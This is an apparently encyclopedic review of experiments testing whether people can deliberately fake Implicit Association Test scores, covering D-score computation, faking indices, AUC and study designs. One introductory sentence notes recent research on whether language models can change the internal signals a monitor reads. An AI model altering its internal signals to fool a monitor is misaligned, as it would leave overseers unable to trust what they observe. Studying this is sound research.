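# Faking studies: whether indirect measures of attitudes and knowledge resist deliberate control

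## What indirect measures are and how the Implicit Association Test is scored

An indirect measure is a psychological test that infers an attitude, a trait or a memory from how a person performs a task, without asking the person to report it. The evidence is usually response speed, errors or bodily signals. Psychologists adopted such tests partly because they hoped people could not easily distort the results. Faking studies test this by instructing people to produce a false result, measuring how far the score moves, and looking for traces that the attempt leaves in the data. Much of this work concerns the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles have used it. In 2025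 and 2026 researchers studied the same question in language models, testing whether a model can change the internal signals that a monitor reads.

### Why not just ask people?

A questionnaire works when people are willing and able to answer it truthfully. The obvious problem is that they may be unwilling. An applicant for a sales job can see which answer to "Are you talkative?" will help. A scientist has little to gain from admitting that cutting corners helps a career. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* uses an IAT to study this belief.

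A less obvious problem is that people may be unable to report their attitudes. Greenwald and Banaji argued in 1995 that past experience can shape people's judgments in ways they cannot find by introspection, so even a candid person would have nothing to report. *Implicit association tests for all* (Santos, Do Bú and colleagues, 2026) traces the IAT to that argument. Greenwald and Banaji had called for a way to measure such influences in individuals, and suggested using either reaction times or the interpretation of ambiguous material. The idea of studying the mind by timing responses is much older. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Lane, Banaji and colleagues) credits it to F. C. Donders, who realised in the mid-nineteenth century that the time a mental operation takes is evidence about the operation.

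*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003), the first paper in the same series, gave two reasons why the IAT seemed useful, besides being easy to adapt. The test appeared to resist people's efforts to present themselves well, and it did not depend on introspection. A test could have either property without the other. The paper also made a strong claim, the one that matters for faking, in describing a public website at Yale. The site was meant as a kind of science-museum exhibit where visitors could experience their own "inability to control the manifestations of automatic associations".

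### Awareness, intention and control

The word *implicit* blurs these distinctions. Corneille and Hütter, in *Implicit?*, separate three uses of it in attitude research: for an indirect procedure, for an automatic process, and for a particular theory of how the mind stores attitudes. Greenwald and colleagues recommended the first use in 2021, for the sensible reason that researchers can readily agree on whether a measure is indirect, but find it much harder to agree on how automatic the thing it measures is. But if *implicit* just means "measured indirectly", calling a test implicit doesn't describe the mind of the person taking it. That requires a further claim, and people tend to conflate three such claims.

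One is that the score reflects something the person is unaware of. The evidence has mostly gone against this claim. In 2014 Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five IATs about social groups before taking them. The median correlation between a person's five predictions and their five scores was .65, as Goedderz and Hahn (2024) recount in *Awareness and Calibration*. Those participants may just have been repeating what everybody knows about prejudice in their society, so Goedderz and Hahn tested baked goods, where there is much less common knowledge to repeat. They had 105 people on the Cologne campus predict and then take IATs that compared croissants, cake, crispbread and two other items with plain bread. These people predicted their own patterns of scores about as accurately as a comparison group had done for social groups. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* reports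 accurate predictions for gender stereotypes too. People are worse at labeling the strength of their reactions. They tended to call scores "mild" for social groups that they would call "moderate" or "strong" for food.

A different claim is that the reaction behind the score starts without the person intending it. Blushing and yawning start this way too, though the person usually knows they are happening. Gawronski (2019) points out that researchers in the tradition of evaluative priming, an older reaction-time method, stress that attitudes become active unintentionally and uncontrollably. They make no claim about awareness, whereas researchers in the IAT tradition stress unawareness. Pennington, Ploszajski and colleagues (2023), in *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures*, describe a related position in the dispute over the IAT. On this view, automaticity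 is a bundle of separate features, including intention, efficiency and control, and a reaction can have some of these without the others.

The remaining claim is that people cannot control the score. Here the blush and the yawn come apart, since most people can stifle a yawn. Control is the only one of the three that a faking study tests. The experimenter gives people a goal that conflicts with their honest result and sees whether the score follows the goal. Suppose it does. Then people can control the score, at least under those instructions, and the question of awareness stays where it was: somebody can respond slowly on purpose without having any idea what their honest score would have been. Equally, a person who correctly predicts that her IAT will favour croissants may be quite unable to make it favour crispbread. (Whether a successful fake would also show that the underlying association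 isn't automatic is a further argument.)

### Seven blocks and two keys

Röhner, Holden and Schütz (2022), in *IAT faking indices revisited*, used an IAT for extraversion, a good example because a person might want to look more or less extraverted. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person presses a left or right key to put each word in its category, as quickly and accurately as possible. There are four categories but only two keys. The two "target" categories are self (*me, own, my, I, self*) and other (*you, others, they, your, them*). The two "attribute" categories are extraversion (*outgoing, talkative, active, sociable, impulsive*) and introversion (*deliberate, reserved, shy, passive, reticent*).

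The table shows the sequence for someone who starts with the easier pairing. The trial numbers come from Röhner and colleagues, and the key arrangement follows the standard procedure.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | self | other |
| 2 | 24 | extraversion | introversion |
| 3 and 4 | 48 each | self + extraversion | other + introversion |
| 5 | 24 | other | self |
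| 6 and 7 | 48 each | other + extraversion | self + introversion |

In Blocks 1, 2 and 5, the person practices a single distinction. The measure compares the two combined tasks, Blocks 3 and 4 against Blocks 6 and 7, where all four categories share the two keys. In the standard procedure, target words and attribute words strictly alternate in these combined blocks, so the person switches between "me or them?" and "outgoing or reserved?" on every trial. Greenwald and colleagues defend this switching because early pilot work repeatedly found larger effects with it.

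Someone who associates herself with being outgoing finds Blocks 3 and 4 easy, because *my* and *talkative* seem to belong together and share a key. In Blocks 6 and 7, *my* shares a key with *shy*, so she slows down and makes more mistakes. Researchers infer the association from the difference in speed, without asking her whether she is an extravert.

Researchers call Blocks 3 and 4 the congruent blocks and Blocks 6 and 7 the incongruent ones. The names reflect what researchers expect, so a very shy person may well be slower on the "congruent" task. Röhner and colleagues had some participants do the incongruent task first, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look like the stronger association.

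Errors also affect the score. In many versions, a red X appears after a wrong key press and timing continues until the person presses the right key, so the response time includes a penalty. In the web data that Greenwald and colleagues analysed in 2003, this made error trials about 500 ms slower than correct ones. In other versions, the researcher replaces the time on each error trial with the block's mean for correct responses plus a penalty, commonly 600 ms. In a block of 48 trials, each error then adds 600/48 = 12.5 ms to the block mean. Ten errors add 125 ms, and a gap of that size between the two tasks is large enough to matter.

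### The D score

The gap in milliseconds between a person's two mean response times is a misleading score, because slow people produce bigger gaps at everything. Greenwald and colleagues showed this with an IAT about George W. Bush and Al Gore that thousands of web visitors took around the 2000 US election. They sorted people who said they strongly supported one of the two candidates into twenty groups by overall speed. By the raw gap, the slowest group's preference for their own candidate appeared 5.96 times as strong as the fastest group's. There is no good reason to believe their preferences differed that much. When the researchers divided each person's gap by the variability of that person's own response times, the ratio fell to 1.42.

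The result of that division is the D score, now the standard way to score an IAT. For one pair of blocks:

D = (incongruent mean − congruent mean) / standard deviation of all trials in both blocks

With this order of subtraction, a positive score on the extraversion IAT means that a person associates the self more strongly with extraversion than with introversion, and a negative score means the reverse.

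In the full procedure, researchers drop any trial longer than 10 seconds. They also drop anyone who responded in under 300 ms on more than a tenth of trials, since people who respond that fast are mostly hitting keys without reading. They then apply the error penalties, compute the fraction once from Blocks 3 and 6 and once from Blocks 4 and 7, and average the two.

In a made-up example simplified to one pair of blocks, an honest respondent averages 700 ms in the congruent block and 850 ms in the incongruent block, and the standard deviation of all her trials is 300 ms. Her D score is therefore (850 − 700)/300 = 0.50. Project Implicit, the website that offers IATs to the public, long used cut-offs of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65 for weak, moderate and strong results, so hers would be moderate.

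D runs from −2 to +2, as Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual‑level precision of implicit measures*, note. The reason for the limit is worth working through, because it comes from something slightly odd in the denominator. That standard deviation ignores which block each trial belongs to, so it picks up two kinds of spread: the scatter inside each block, and the distance between the blocks. Write G for the gap between the two means and s for the typical scatter inside a block. With equal numbers of trials in each block,

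SD² = s² + (G/2)²

Even if a person's response times did not vary within a block, so that s was zero, SD would still be G/2, and D would be G divided by G/2, which is 2. This limit assumes that the same response times are used in the top and the bottom of the fraction. A penalty added only to the means could in principle push a score past it. The effect size Cohen's d has no upper limit because it divides only by the variation within blocks. For the honest respondent, s is about 290 ms and d would be 0.52, so the choice between D and d hardly matters.

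It matters more for people with steadier response times. If her gap stays at 150 ms but the scatter inside each block falls to 100 ms, the overall standard deviation falls to 125 ms and D rises to 1.20, even though the incongruent task slows her by the same amount as before. *Implications of the Implicit Association Test D-Transformation for Psychological Assessment* (2015) notes that without substantial random noise in their response times, all individuals would get extreme scores. D can therefore change because the gap changes or because the scatter does, and nobody can tell which from D alone.

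A single D score is imprecise. Cummins and Hussey discuss the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of scores across people multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between two sittings of the same test. Greenwald and colleagues put r for IATs at about .50 on average. In the control group of Röhner and colleagues, the standard deviation of D was 0.41 at the first sitting. These figures give a standard error of about 0.29 and a 95% interval for the honest respondent from roughly −0.07 to 1.07, which ranges from no association to a very strong one. The interval is only a rough guide because, as Cummins and Hussey object, this method treats everybody's score as equally precise, which is surely false. Still, it is wide enough that a fair-sized change in one person's score between two sittings might be noise. Some change is also systematic, since people's first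 IAT score tends to be more extreme than their later ones.

### Hit rates, false alarms and AUC

An honest introvert and an extravert who is faking can both score −0.20, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires another number from the same responses, which researchers call a faking index. A simple candidate is how much slower a person is in a block than in the same block at baseline, when they took the test under ordinary instructions before any instruction to fake.

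In an invented example, four fakers slow down by 400, 250, 150 and 50 ms, and four honest people who take the test twice change by 200, 100, 0 and −50 ms. Flagging everyone who slows down by more than 175 ms catches two of the four fakers, a hit rate of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the four honest people, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Lowering the cut-off to 75 ms raises the hit rate to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. In general, a lower cut-off catches more fakers but also flags more honest people. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all possible cut-offs gives a curve.

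The area under that curve (AUC) summarizes the index without relying on a single cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faker scores higher on the index than a randomly chosen honest person. The example has sixteen faker–honest pairs. The fakers at 400 and 250 ms score higher than all four honest people, the one at 150 ms scores higher than three, and the one at 50 ms scores higher than two. The faker therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of .81. An index unrelated to faking would have an AUC of .50 on average. A value well below .50 means that fakers tend to score lower than honest people, and the index is just as informative once the examiner reverses it.

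Röhner and colleagues cite a convention that an AUC of .70 to .80 is acceptable discrimination, so the invented index would qualify. It could still be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because the AUC does not depend on how common faking is. If 100 of 1,000 job applicants fake, an examiner who uses the 175 ms cut-off will flag 50 fakers and 225 honest people, so about four out of five of her accusations will be wrong.

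## How a faking experiment works and what instructed faking can stand for

When a woman scores 0.10 on an extraversion IAT, nobody can look up how extraverted she really is to check whether she distorted the result. A faking experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter knows who was instructed to fake. If those people's scores change and those of comparable people without the instruction don't, the instruction caused the change, whatever anyone's true attitude is.

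Cvencek, Greenwald and colleagues, in *Faking of the Implicit Association Test Is Statistically Detectable and Partly Correctable* (2010), taught students a way to distort an IAT and then searched the students' data for signs of distortion. They acknowledge that this can look circular, but argue that a test for faking has to be developed with people who are known to have faked, just as a test for HIV has to be developed with people who are known to have the infection. Otherwise, nobody could tell how often the test is right.

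The comparison is sound, but an infection test developed only on patients with one laboratory strain might miss the strains in circulation. Similarly, Cvencek and colleagues told their fakers to slow down, so an index that picks them out might only pick out people who slow down. The label "told to fake" is also looser than "infected", because it describes the experimenter's instruction rather than the person's state. The person may have ignored the instruction or tried to fake and failed.

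Röhner, Schröder-Abé and Schütz (2013), in *What do fakers actually do to fake the IAT?*, have a different reply to the circularity charge. Even when the experimenter asks for faking, it remains an open question which behaviors move the score. Of their 84 participants, 56 were instructed to fake, at first without any hint about how. A strategy that should work in theory can fail, because someone who speeds up in one block may make more errors there, and the time penalties cancel the gain.

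### Baseline, instruction, second test

The extraversion data that Röhner and colleagues published in 2022 come from a typical design. All 750 participants, nearly all of them students, took the IAT under ordinary instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned 247 of them to fake high extraversion and 258 to fake low, while the other 245 just took the test again.

The fakers got a story along with the instruction. In the "high" version, they had been out of work for a year and could improve their chance at a very attractive job by looking extraverted. In the "low" version, the job was unattractive, but they had to apply or risk losing their unemployment benefits, so they could try to avoid getting it by looking introverted.

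The plain retest group is there because honest scores also change between sittings, as people get used to the task. Each person kept the same block order both times, so any advantage for the pairing that comes first should affect both scores alike.

Cvencek and colleagues used each participant as both faker and control. Their 47 students took three IATs measuring how strongly they associated themselves with male or female, and faked one of them. Women read instructions to respond as if they were men, going deliberately slowly when *self* and *female* shared a key and quickly when *other* and *female* did. About half the students faked the second test and the rest faked the third. If everyone had faked the last test, the researchers could not have separated the effects of faking from those of practice. The drawback of splitting them is that half of the later "honest" scores come from people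 who have just learned how to fake.

### Direction, knowledge, practice and stakes

Results of faking experiments often differ because researchers ask participants to do different things. In *Lying on the Dissection Table*, Röhner, Thoss and Schütz (2022) list the conditions that matter, including the direction of faking, what fakers know, and how much they have practiced.

The same instruction to fake a high or low score can require different changes from different people. An extravert trying to look extraverted only has to exaggerate, while an introvert has to reverse her usual pattern. In *Exaggeration is Harder Than Understatement, but Practice Makes Perfect!*, a 2011 experiment with a self-esteem IAT, success in most of the faking attempts depended on the person's baseline score.

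In naive faking, people know which impression to give but not how to produce it. In informed faking, they also know a strategy that works. Röhner and colleagues taught people such a strategy in the 2013 study by explaining how the score depends on the two combined tasks and recommending which one to do slowly and which one fast. Naive faking better represents an applicant who takes the test without preparation, while informed faking is closer to what an applicant who has read about the test online might do.

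The effects of practice and knowledge are hard to separate. Participants have to make the naive attempt before they are told the strategy, so informed fakers have more practice as well as more information. The 2013 study tried to limit this by switching directions, so that people who had faked low naively later faked high with the strategy. But the 2011 experiment found that people who had practiced faking in one direction succeeded in the other without further practice, so the switch probably doesn't remove the problem. An honest baseline IAT also gives participants practice, so a design that begins with one can't test whether people can fake the first IAT they ever see, which earlier research had found to be almost impossible.

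Then there is the stake. In the job stories it is imaginary: the student who fakes badly still gets her course credit.

### Three measures of success

Faking succeeds when a score changes in the instructed direction by more than repeating the test would produce. Researchers have measured this in three ways, and the 2013 study's group means for the naive attempt, with 28 people in each group, show how the results differ.

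| Group | Baseline D | Second D | Change in instructed direction | Does the mean change sign? | Change after allowing for retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake low | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.50 | yes | 0.45 |
| Fake high | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.32 | no | 0.37 |
| Retest only | 0.36 | 0.31 | – | no | – |

The most common measure is D change, the faked score minus an unfaked one. Cvencek and colleagues used the unfaked score from the test immediately before the faked one, partly because their participants were getting faster from test to test. Fakers' scores changed by about 0.9 on average when they faked and by about zero when they didn't.

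D change is unreliable for an individual because it contains the noise of two tests. The spread and retest correlation given earlier imply that honest people's changes have a standard deviation of about 0.41. (In the study by Cvencek and colleagues, it was 0.51 for men and 0.38 for women.) So roughly one honest person in six will move by more than 0.4 in the direction the experimenter is testing. Scores also tend to be less extreme on a retest, so a person who started out positive will tend to score lower the second time, which will look like slight faking low or a failure to fake high.

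Sign reversal is a cruder measure, by which a faker succeeds if a positive score turns negative, or the reverse. Agosta and colleagues used it with IATs about autobiographical memories. Röhner and colleagues object that the zero point of an IAT is arbitrary, because a D of 0 means equal speed in the two tasks, which need not mean that the person has no preference. Sign reversal also counts a drop from 0.05 to −0.05 as success, but not a drop from 1.00 to 0.05. With the reliability assumed above and an average score of about 0.2, an honest person who scores 0.10 has roughly a one in three chance of a negative score next time. In the table, the fake-high group did what the experimenters asked, but its mean was already positive, so raising it could not change its sign.

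The third measure deals with retest effects by asking whether the change depends on the group, which statisticians call a group-by-score interaction. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

net shift = (fakers' second mean − fakers' baseline mean) − (retest group's second mean − retest group's baseline mean)

For the fake-low group this gives (−0.23 − 0.27) − (0.31 − 0.36) = −0.45. The correction is small here. It makes the change slightly smaller for the fake-low group and slightly larger for the fake-high group, as the last column of the table shows. Röhner and colleagues compared the measures in 2022 and generally reached the same conclusions about which strategies succeed whether they used D change or an interaction.

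An interaction only describes group averages. A net shift of 0.45 could mean that everybody moved by 0.45, or that half the group moved by 0.90 and the other half did not know what to do and stayed put. Treating the interaction as evidence of faking also assumes that the groups started at the same level. In the table, the fake-high group starts at 0.09 and the retest group at 0.36. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups that start unusually low tend to drift up even without faking, so some of the apparent success may be drift.

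The measured effect of faking depends heavily on the baseline, as an apparent misprint in the 2022 article shows. The article gives the fake-low group a baseline of −0.24 and a faked score of −0.20, which would mean that 258 people trying to look introverted scored slightly more extraverted. But the same table marks their baseline as no different from the other groups' (0.21 and 0.19) and their change as significant, so the minus sign on the baseline is almost certainly an error. With a baseline of 0.24, the group's score fell by 0.44.

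### Do people fake when nobody asks them to?

Participants in these experiments have permission to fake, so they have no reason to feel guilty or fear being caught, and they may well treat the task as a puzzle. Researchers who study feigned memory loss have seen this affect how people fake. People instructed to feign memory loss tend to exaggerate it more than claimants suspected of feigning it for money.

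*A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports a similar gap for personality questionnaires that make people choose between statements instead of rating each one. Scores generally shifted more in experiments than among real job applicants. But real applicants do shift their answers on ordinary questionnaires. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, compared teacher-training candidates' scores when their selection depended on the result and when little did. The candidates looked better on all five traits when selection was at stake, by 0.94 standard deviations for emotional stability but only 0.19 for agreeableness.

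This kind of evidence is scarce for IATs. Cvencek and colleagues reanalysed data from prisoners with an obvious motive to fake, but nobody knew which prisoners had faked. Wolff, Schindler and Brand (2015), in *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures*, tried to create such a motive in the laboratory without mentioning faking.

They recruited 65 university sports students who competed regularly and told them that the study would check whether two tests of attitudes to doping gave comparable results. One was a 17-item questionnaire, scored from 17 to 102, with statements such as "Legalizing performance enhancements would be beneficial for sports". The other was a brief IAT, which has only two combined blocks, here of 20 trials each. Pictures related to doping shared a key with "like" in one block and with "dislike" in the other. A higher questionnaire score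 or a higher D on the brief IAT meant a more lenient attitude. Everyone first did a practice run of the brief IAT, so that faking it would at least be feasible.

As an incentive, 30 randomly chosen students were then told that the university wanted to discourage lenient attitudes to doping. Anyone whose results on the two tests were "too positive" would supposedly have to stay for a tedious, automated 45-minute anti-doping lecture, while everyone else could go home. The other 35 students were told that nobody would evaluate the direction of their scores. Both groups took the brief IAT and then the questionnaire, and no lecture followed.

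The threat worked on the questionnaire. The students who faced the lecture averaged 26.6 points and the others 30.7, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (p = .02). On the brief IAT, the threatened group averaged −0.27 and the control group −0.37. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = .45), and the threatened group looked slightly less opposed to doping than the control group, even though they had a reason to look strongly against it.

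Wolff and colleagues conclude that the brief IAT is relatively robust against spontaneous faking. The reported means and standard deviations for the 65 participants give a 95% interval for the incentive's effect on D from about 0.14 in the faking direction to 0.34 in the other. A shift as large as the questionnaire's, 0.6 standard deviations, would have been about 0.30 on D in the faking direction. The interval excludes this even though the groups were small, so the two measures probably did respond differently.

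The study can't rule out that a minority faked successfully. If ten of the thirty had each moved their score by 0.40, the group mean would have moved by only 0.13. There is no obvious sign of such people (the most negative score in the study came from the control group), but subtle fakers wouldn't stand out.

It is also unclear how many students had a reason to try faking. They were already against doping, since the control group's average questionnaire score was not far above the minimum of 17 and its mean D was clearly negative. A threatened student might reasonably have thought that responding honestly would be enough to avoid the threatened outcome. The incentive therefore tested whether people would exaggerate an attitude they already held, which is a weaker test than whether they could hide one.

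Two students admitted to faking the questionnaire and none to faking the brief IAT. These answers reveal little, because students who hoped to avoid a lecture would be expected to deny faking whether or not they had done it. Two thirds of the threatened group could remember the name of the lecture program, so most had taken in the threat. Wolff and colleagues used the practice run only for familiarization and compared the groups only after the threat, so they had no baseline to correct for differences that already existed between the groups.

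### Able and inclined

Wolff and colleagues say they can't tell whether their students were unable or unwilling to fake the brief IAT. Two related experiments with the same doping test help a little. In one, reported in *Cerebral correlates of faking* (Schindler, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), the researchers told 20 students to fake by slowing down in the block that contradicted the impression they wanted to give. Their mean D score went from −0.26 to −0.99 when they faked opposition to doping, and to 1.27 when they faked approval. So faking can shift scores on this test a long way, including in the direction the lecture was meant to encourage.

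Not knowing how to fake the test is unlikely to fully explain the lecture result with the threatened students. In *Uninstructed BIAT faking when ego depleted or in normal state* (Wolff, Schindler and colleagues, 2016), 22 students were told to fake but given no strategy (hence "uninstructed"). They still managed to look more opposed to doping, though less so than people who had received a strategy. An explicit request to fake therefore seems to add something, maybe the willingness to try, or maybe just the idea that a reaction-time test can be tricked. The comparison is loose, since these students had taken two brief IATs before they faked and the sports students only one.

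The 2016 article separates the "principal fakeability" of a test from the faking that happens in the real world, and the two can differ greatly. The average shift in a real group of applicants is the share who try to fake multiplied by the average shift among those who try. An instructed experiment pushes the share as close to 100% as it can, so it estimates the average shift among those who try. If one applicant in five tries and each of them shifts their score by 0.5, the group's average moves by 0.1, which would be hard to notice but is still enough to change who gets the job.

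Instructed faking is the right test of the claim that people cannot control their IAT scores, and one clear case of successful faking is enough to refute it. It is less useful for predicting how much people fake in real assessments. It may exaggerate what applicants do, for the reasons above, but it doesn't set an upper limit either, because a student competing for an imaginary job has less reason to prepare than someone whose parole depends on the result.

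## How far people can shift an IAT score

The first researchers who asked people to fake an IAT mostly found that people could not do it. Later experiments produced clear shifts in scores, some large enough to make a strong association appear reversed. Participants differed in how much they knew about the test when they tried to fake it, which explains some of the disagreement between these results.

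### Trying without knowing how

In three early experiments, participants had to fake an IAT result or make a good impression without instructions on how to do it. Banse, Seise and Zerbes (2001) used an IAT on attitudes to homosexuality, Asendorpf, Banse and Mücke (2002) one on shyness, and Egloff and Schmukle (2002) one on anxiety. Cvencek and colleagues count all three attempts as unsuccessful.

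Kim (2003) found the same result for an attitude that few people would bother to hide, a liking for flowers. According to Schindler and colleagues, participants who tried to conceal it succeeded only when Kim told them to respond more slowly while *flower* and *like* shared a key. So participants were able to slow down on purpose, but those who weren't told to seem not to have thought of doing it, or of doing it in that block.

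A failure here means the group's average did not move detectably, so small shifts may still have occurred. With 30 people in each group and the usual spread of D scores (about 0.41), an experiment has only an even chance of detecting a true shift of 0.2.

### After an earlier test

Steffens (2004), in *Is the Implicit Association Test Immune to Faking?*, tested IATs for conscientiousness and extraversion in two separate experiments. Participants took the test honestly and then tried to look conscientious or unconscientious, or extraverted or introverted. They could not reliably change their conscientiousness scores, but they could make themselves look more extraverted. Steffens concluded that limited experience with the test is enough to make it fakeable. But every participant had some experience before trying to fake, because the honest test always came first.

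Fiedler and Bluemke (2005) examined experience more closely in three experiments that asked German participants to appear unprejudiced against Turks. The experiments had 50, 35 and 59 participants, according to a later reanalysis by Cvencek and colleagues. Some participants received only the goal. Others also learned that an examiner would interpret fast responses in the congruent block and slow responses in the incongruent one as prejudice. Still others received direct advice to slow down in the congruent block and not to bother speeding up in the incongruent one.

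Only the third experiment had a comparison group that repeated the test without faking. Scores moved in the pro-Turkish direction in both groups, by an average of 0.68 among the fakers and 0.23 in the comparison group, so about a third of the fakers' apparent success came from taking the test twice. The remaining 0.45 is unlikely to be chance (p = .02). The fakers' shifts also varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.78 compared with 0.39 in the comparison group. Some fakers probably shifted their scores a lot and others hardly at all.

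Fiedler and Bluemke's results support two conclusions about experience, as Cvencek and colleagues summarize them. People seem to need at least one earlier IAT before they can apply any faking strategy. But having taken one is not enough by itself, since scores reversed only when the participants had instructions to fake. (Experts who inspected the data could not pick out the fakers.)

McDaniel, Beier and colleagues (2009), in *An assessment of the fakeability of self-report and implicit personality measures*, repeated Steffens's comparison in English and varied whether students answered honestly or faked first. They asked 33 American undergraduates to appear as extraverted and conscientious as possible, telling them that employers value both traits. They excluded four who had not followed instructions, which left 15 who answered honestly first and 14 who faked first.

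Overall, the students' average extraversion score rose from −0.04 when they were honest to 0.39 when they faked. It rose by 0.56 among those who already knew the test and by 0.30 among those who faked first. McDaniel and colleagues conclude that experience made this IAT easier to fake, but the difference between such small groups could easily be due to chance (p = .14).

The shift of 0.30 in the group that faked first was significant (p = .03), but it is weaker evidence than it seems that people can fake their first IAT. Everyone took both IATs under each instruction, in varying order, so about half of these 14 students had already completed the conscientiousness IAT when they reached the extraversion one. Only about seven were faking the first IAT they had ever seen.

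On the conscientiousness IAT, the students failed just as Steffens's participants had. Their average was 0.41 when they were honest and 0.46 when they faked (p = .49), though they believed they had made a more conscientious impression. McDaniel and colleagues suggest that extraversion is easier to observe in people and so better established in memory. Another possible explanation is that the honest conscientiousness scores were already too high to rise further. The faked averages on the two tests were nearly the same, so perhaps about 0.4 is as far as an uninformed person gets by trying to look good. This can't fully explain the result, though, because some of Steffens's participants tried to look *un*conscientious and also failed, even though their scores should have had plenty of room to fall.

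National identity was easier to fake. Cvencek and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Brown, Gray and Snowden in which 40 Welsh and 42 English people took an IAT on attitudes to Wales and England. Half of each group then retook it, responding as someone of the other nationality. Allowing for the change in people who just repeated the test, the Welsh fakers shifted by 0.50 and the English fakers by 0.33. The correlation between scores and nationality was .67 when everyone answered honestly but .05 when the data included faking, so readers could no longer tell from the scores who was Welsh.

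### Being told what to do

"Respond as an English person" gives someone a goal but no method. Stieger and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional Faking of the Single Category Implicit Association Test*, tested how specific a method has to be in an online experiment on anxiety with a large and varied sample. Some participants received a specific instruction, such as "Slow down your reactions", and others a vaguer one, such as "Alter your reaction times", immediately before the blocks that determine the score.

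Only the specific instruction worked. The vaguer one revealed that the test depends on speed, which many first-time respondents may not realise, but apparently people also need to know when to speed up and when to slow down. Anxiety is therefore not especially hard to fake on an IAT if somebody explains how, which helps to explain the failure that Egloff and Schmukle had reported nine years earlier with the same trait.

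Stieger and colleagues gave the same instructions for a single-category IAT, which drops one of the two target categories. It can measure how strongly people associate themselves with anxiety, for example, without needing "other people" as a contrast. Participants given the specific instruction shifted their scores further on this version than on the standard one, and the vague instruction again had no effect. The single-category version was also less internally consistent, which makes it a poor choice where faking is a concern.

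Advice also increased the shift in the 2013 extraversion study by Röhner and colleagues. Before receiving advice, fakers shifted their scores by 0.45 towards introversion or 0.37 towards extraversion. The shift towards extraversion is uncertain, because the group faking it did not score significantly higher than people who merely repeated the test. After the fakers were given a strategy and swapped directions, the group now faking extraversion averaged 1.04, a net shift of 0.80 from its honest baseline, and the group now faking introversion averaged −0.79, a net shift of 0.85.

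The informed extraverts' scores also varied less than when the same people had answered honestly (a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.46), so the advice must have worked for nearly all of them. The informed introverts varied much more (0.68), and some of them probably gained little from the advice.

### Attitudes learned a few minutes ago

De Houwer, Beckers and Moors (2007) studied attitudes to fictitious social groups, which participants could have learned about only in the experiment. Cvencek and colleagues describe such attitudes as relatively easy to fake, whereas people have limited success faking established ones.

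This result has a few plausible explanations. A newly learned association has had no years of repetition behind it, so the response the faker has to override may be weaker. The faker also knows exactly what the experimenter taught her, and therefore which way her honest score would point, whereas someone with a real attitude to Turks or to herself may be less sure. And because invented group names carry no other meaning, she could imagine that the two descriptions belonged to the opposite groups and then do the test as fast as possible. That would temporarily change the association rather than hide it. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether people can disguise an attitude they have held since childhood.

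### Five tests in a row

These experiments each varied one or two conditions at a time, whereas *Exaggeration is Harder Than Understatement, but Practice Makes Perfect!*, the 2011 self-esteem experiment by Röhner, Schröder-Abé and Schütz, varied advice, direction and practice with the same people. Much of the detail comes from the conference slides for *Fakeability of a Self-Esteem IAT*, which Schröder-Abé, Röhner and colleagues presented in Ghent in 2009.

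The 84 participants had an average age of 22, and nearly three quarters were psychology students. Their IAT paired words for self or others with pleasant words such as *joy* and *holiday* or unpleasant ones such as *grief* and *stench*. A high score meant that a person associated themselves with pleasant things. Participants were split into three groups of 28. One group took the test five times without faking. The other two imagined applying for a job. One of these groups had to fake high self-esteem because they wanted the job in the scenario, and the other had to fake low self-esteem because they didn't.

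The table compares each faking group with the group that never faked.

| Occasion | What the fakers received | Began by faking high | Began by faking low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary instructions | no difference | no difference |
| 2 | a goal only | no difference | lower |
| 3 | a goal and a strategy | higher, but p = .09 | lower |
| 4 | the same again | higher | lower |
| 5 | the opposite goal and a strategy | lower | higher |

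The German poster *Explizites Fälschen Impliziter Assoziationstests*, by Röhner, Schröder-Abé and colleagues, reports that participants could fake low self-esteem on their second test, after taking the test once honestly and without any advice. They scored lower than the comparison group. Participants who tried to fake high self-esteem did not succeed at that stage. The researchers had expected people to need a strategy to fake in either direction.

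It makes sense that people can lower a self-esteem IAT score more than they can raise it. Most people already associate themselves with pleasant things, so their honest scores are usually well above zero. They can lower their scores a lot by disrupting a task that normally goes smoothly, but to raise them they have to improve on a performance that is already good. Schröder-Abé and colleagues also found larger effects for faking low, which they attribute to a ceiling effect, and they found a similar pattern on a self-esteem questionnaire.

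The evidence that practice helps is less solid than the article's title suggests. The claim rests on the group that began by faking high, which missed significance on its first attempt with a strategy (p = .09) and reached it on the second. With 28 people per group, p = .09 is quite compatible with a real shift on the first attempt, so reaching significance on the second does not establish that the participants had improved. The researchers reported only a weak indication of practice effects in their slides but treated the practice hypothesis as confirmed in their poster.

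The reversal on the fifth occasion is clearer. Both groups immediately produced the opposite result. The group now faking high for the first time succeeded in one attempt, whereas the group that began by faking high had needed two attempts with a strategy. The researchers interpret this as a transfer of skill. The two strategies are mirror images, so transfer is plausible. Anyone who has learned to treat the two combined tasks differently only has to swap them. However, the participants also received instructions for the new direction, so they did not have to work out the swap themselves. The experiment shows that they could carry out the reversed strategy without rehearsal, but not that they understood the test.

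In the 2013 extraversion study, naive faking again lowered scores more convincingly than it raised them. This may not be an independent replication, because both samples consist of 84 people, 64 of them women, with an average age of 22.4 years and a standard deviation of 4.5. They may well be the same people taking two different IATs. The much larger 2022 data of Röhner and colleagues provide better support. In those data, people faking introversion without advice lowered their scores by about 0.44, which is very close to the earlier figure.

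### The same people on questionnaires

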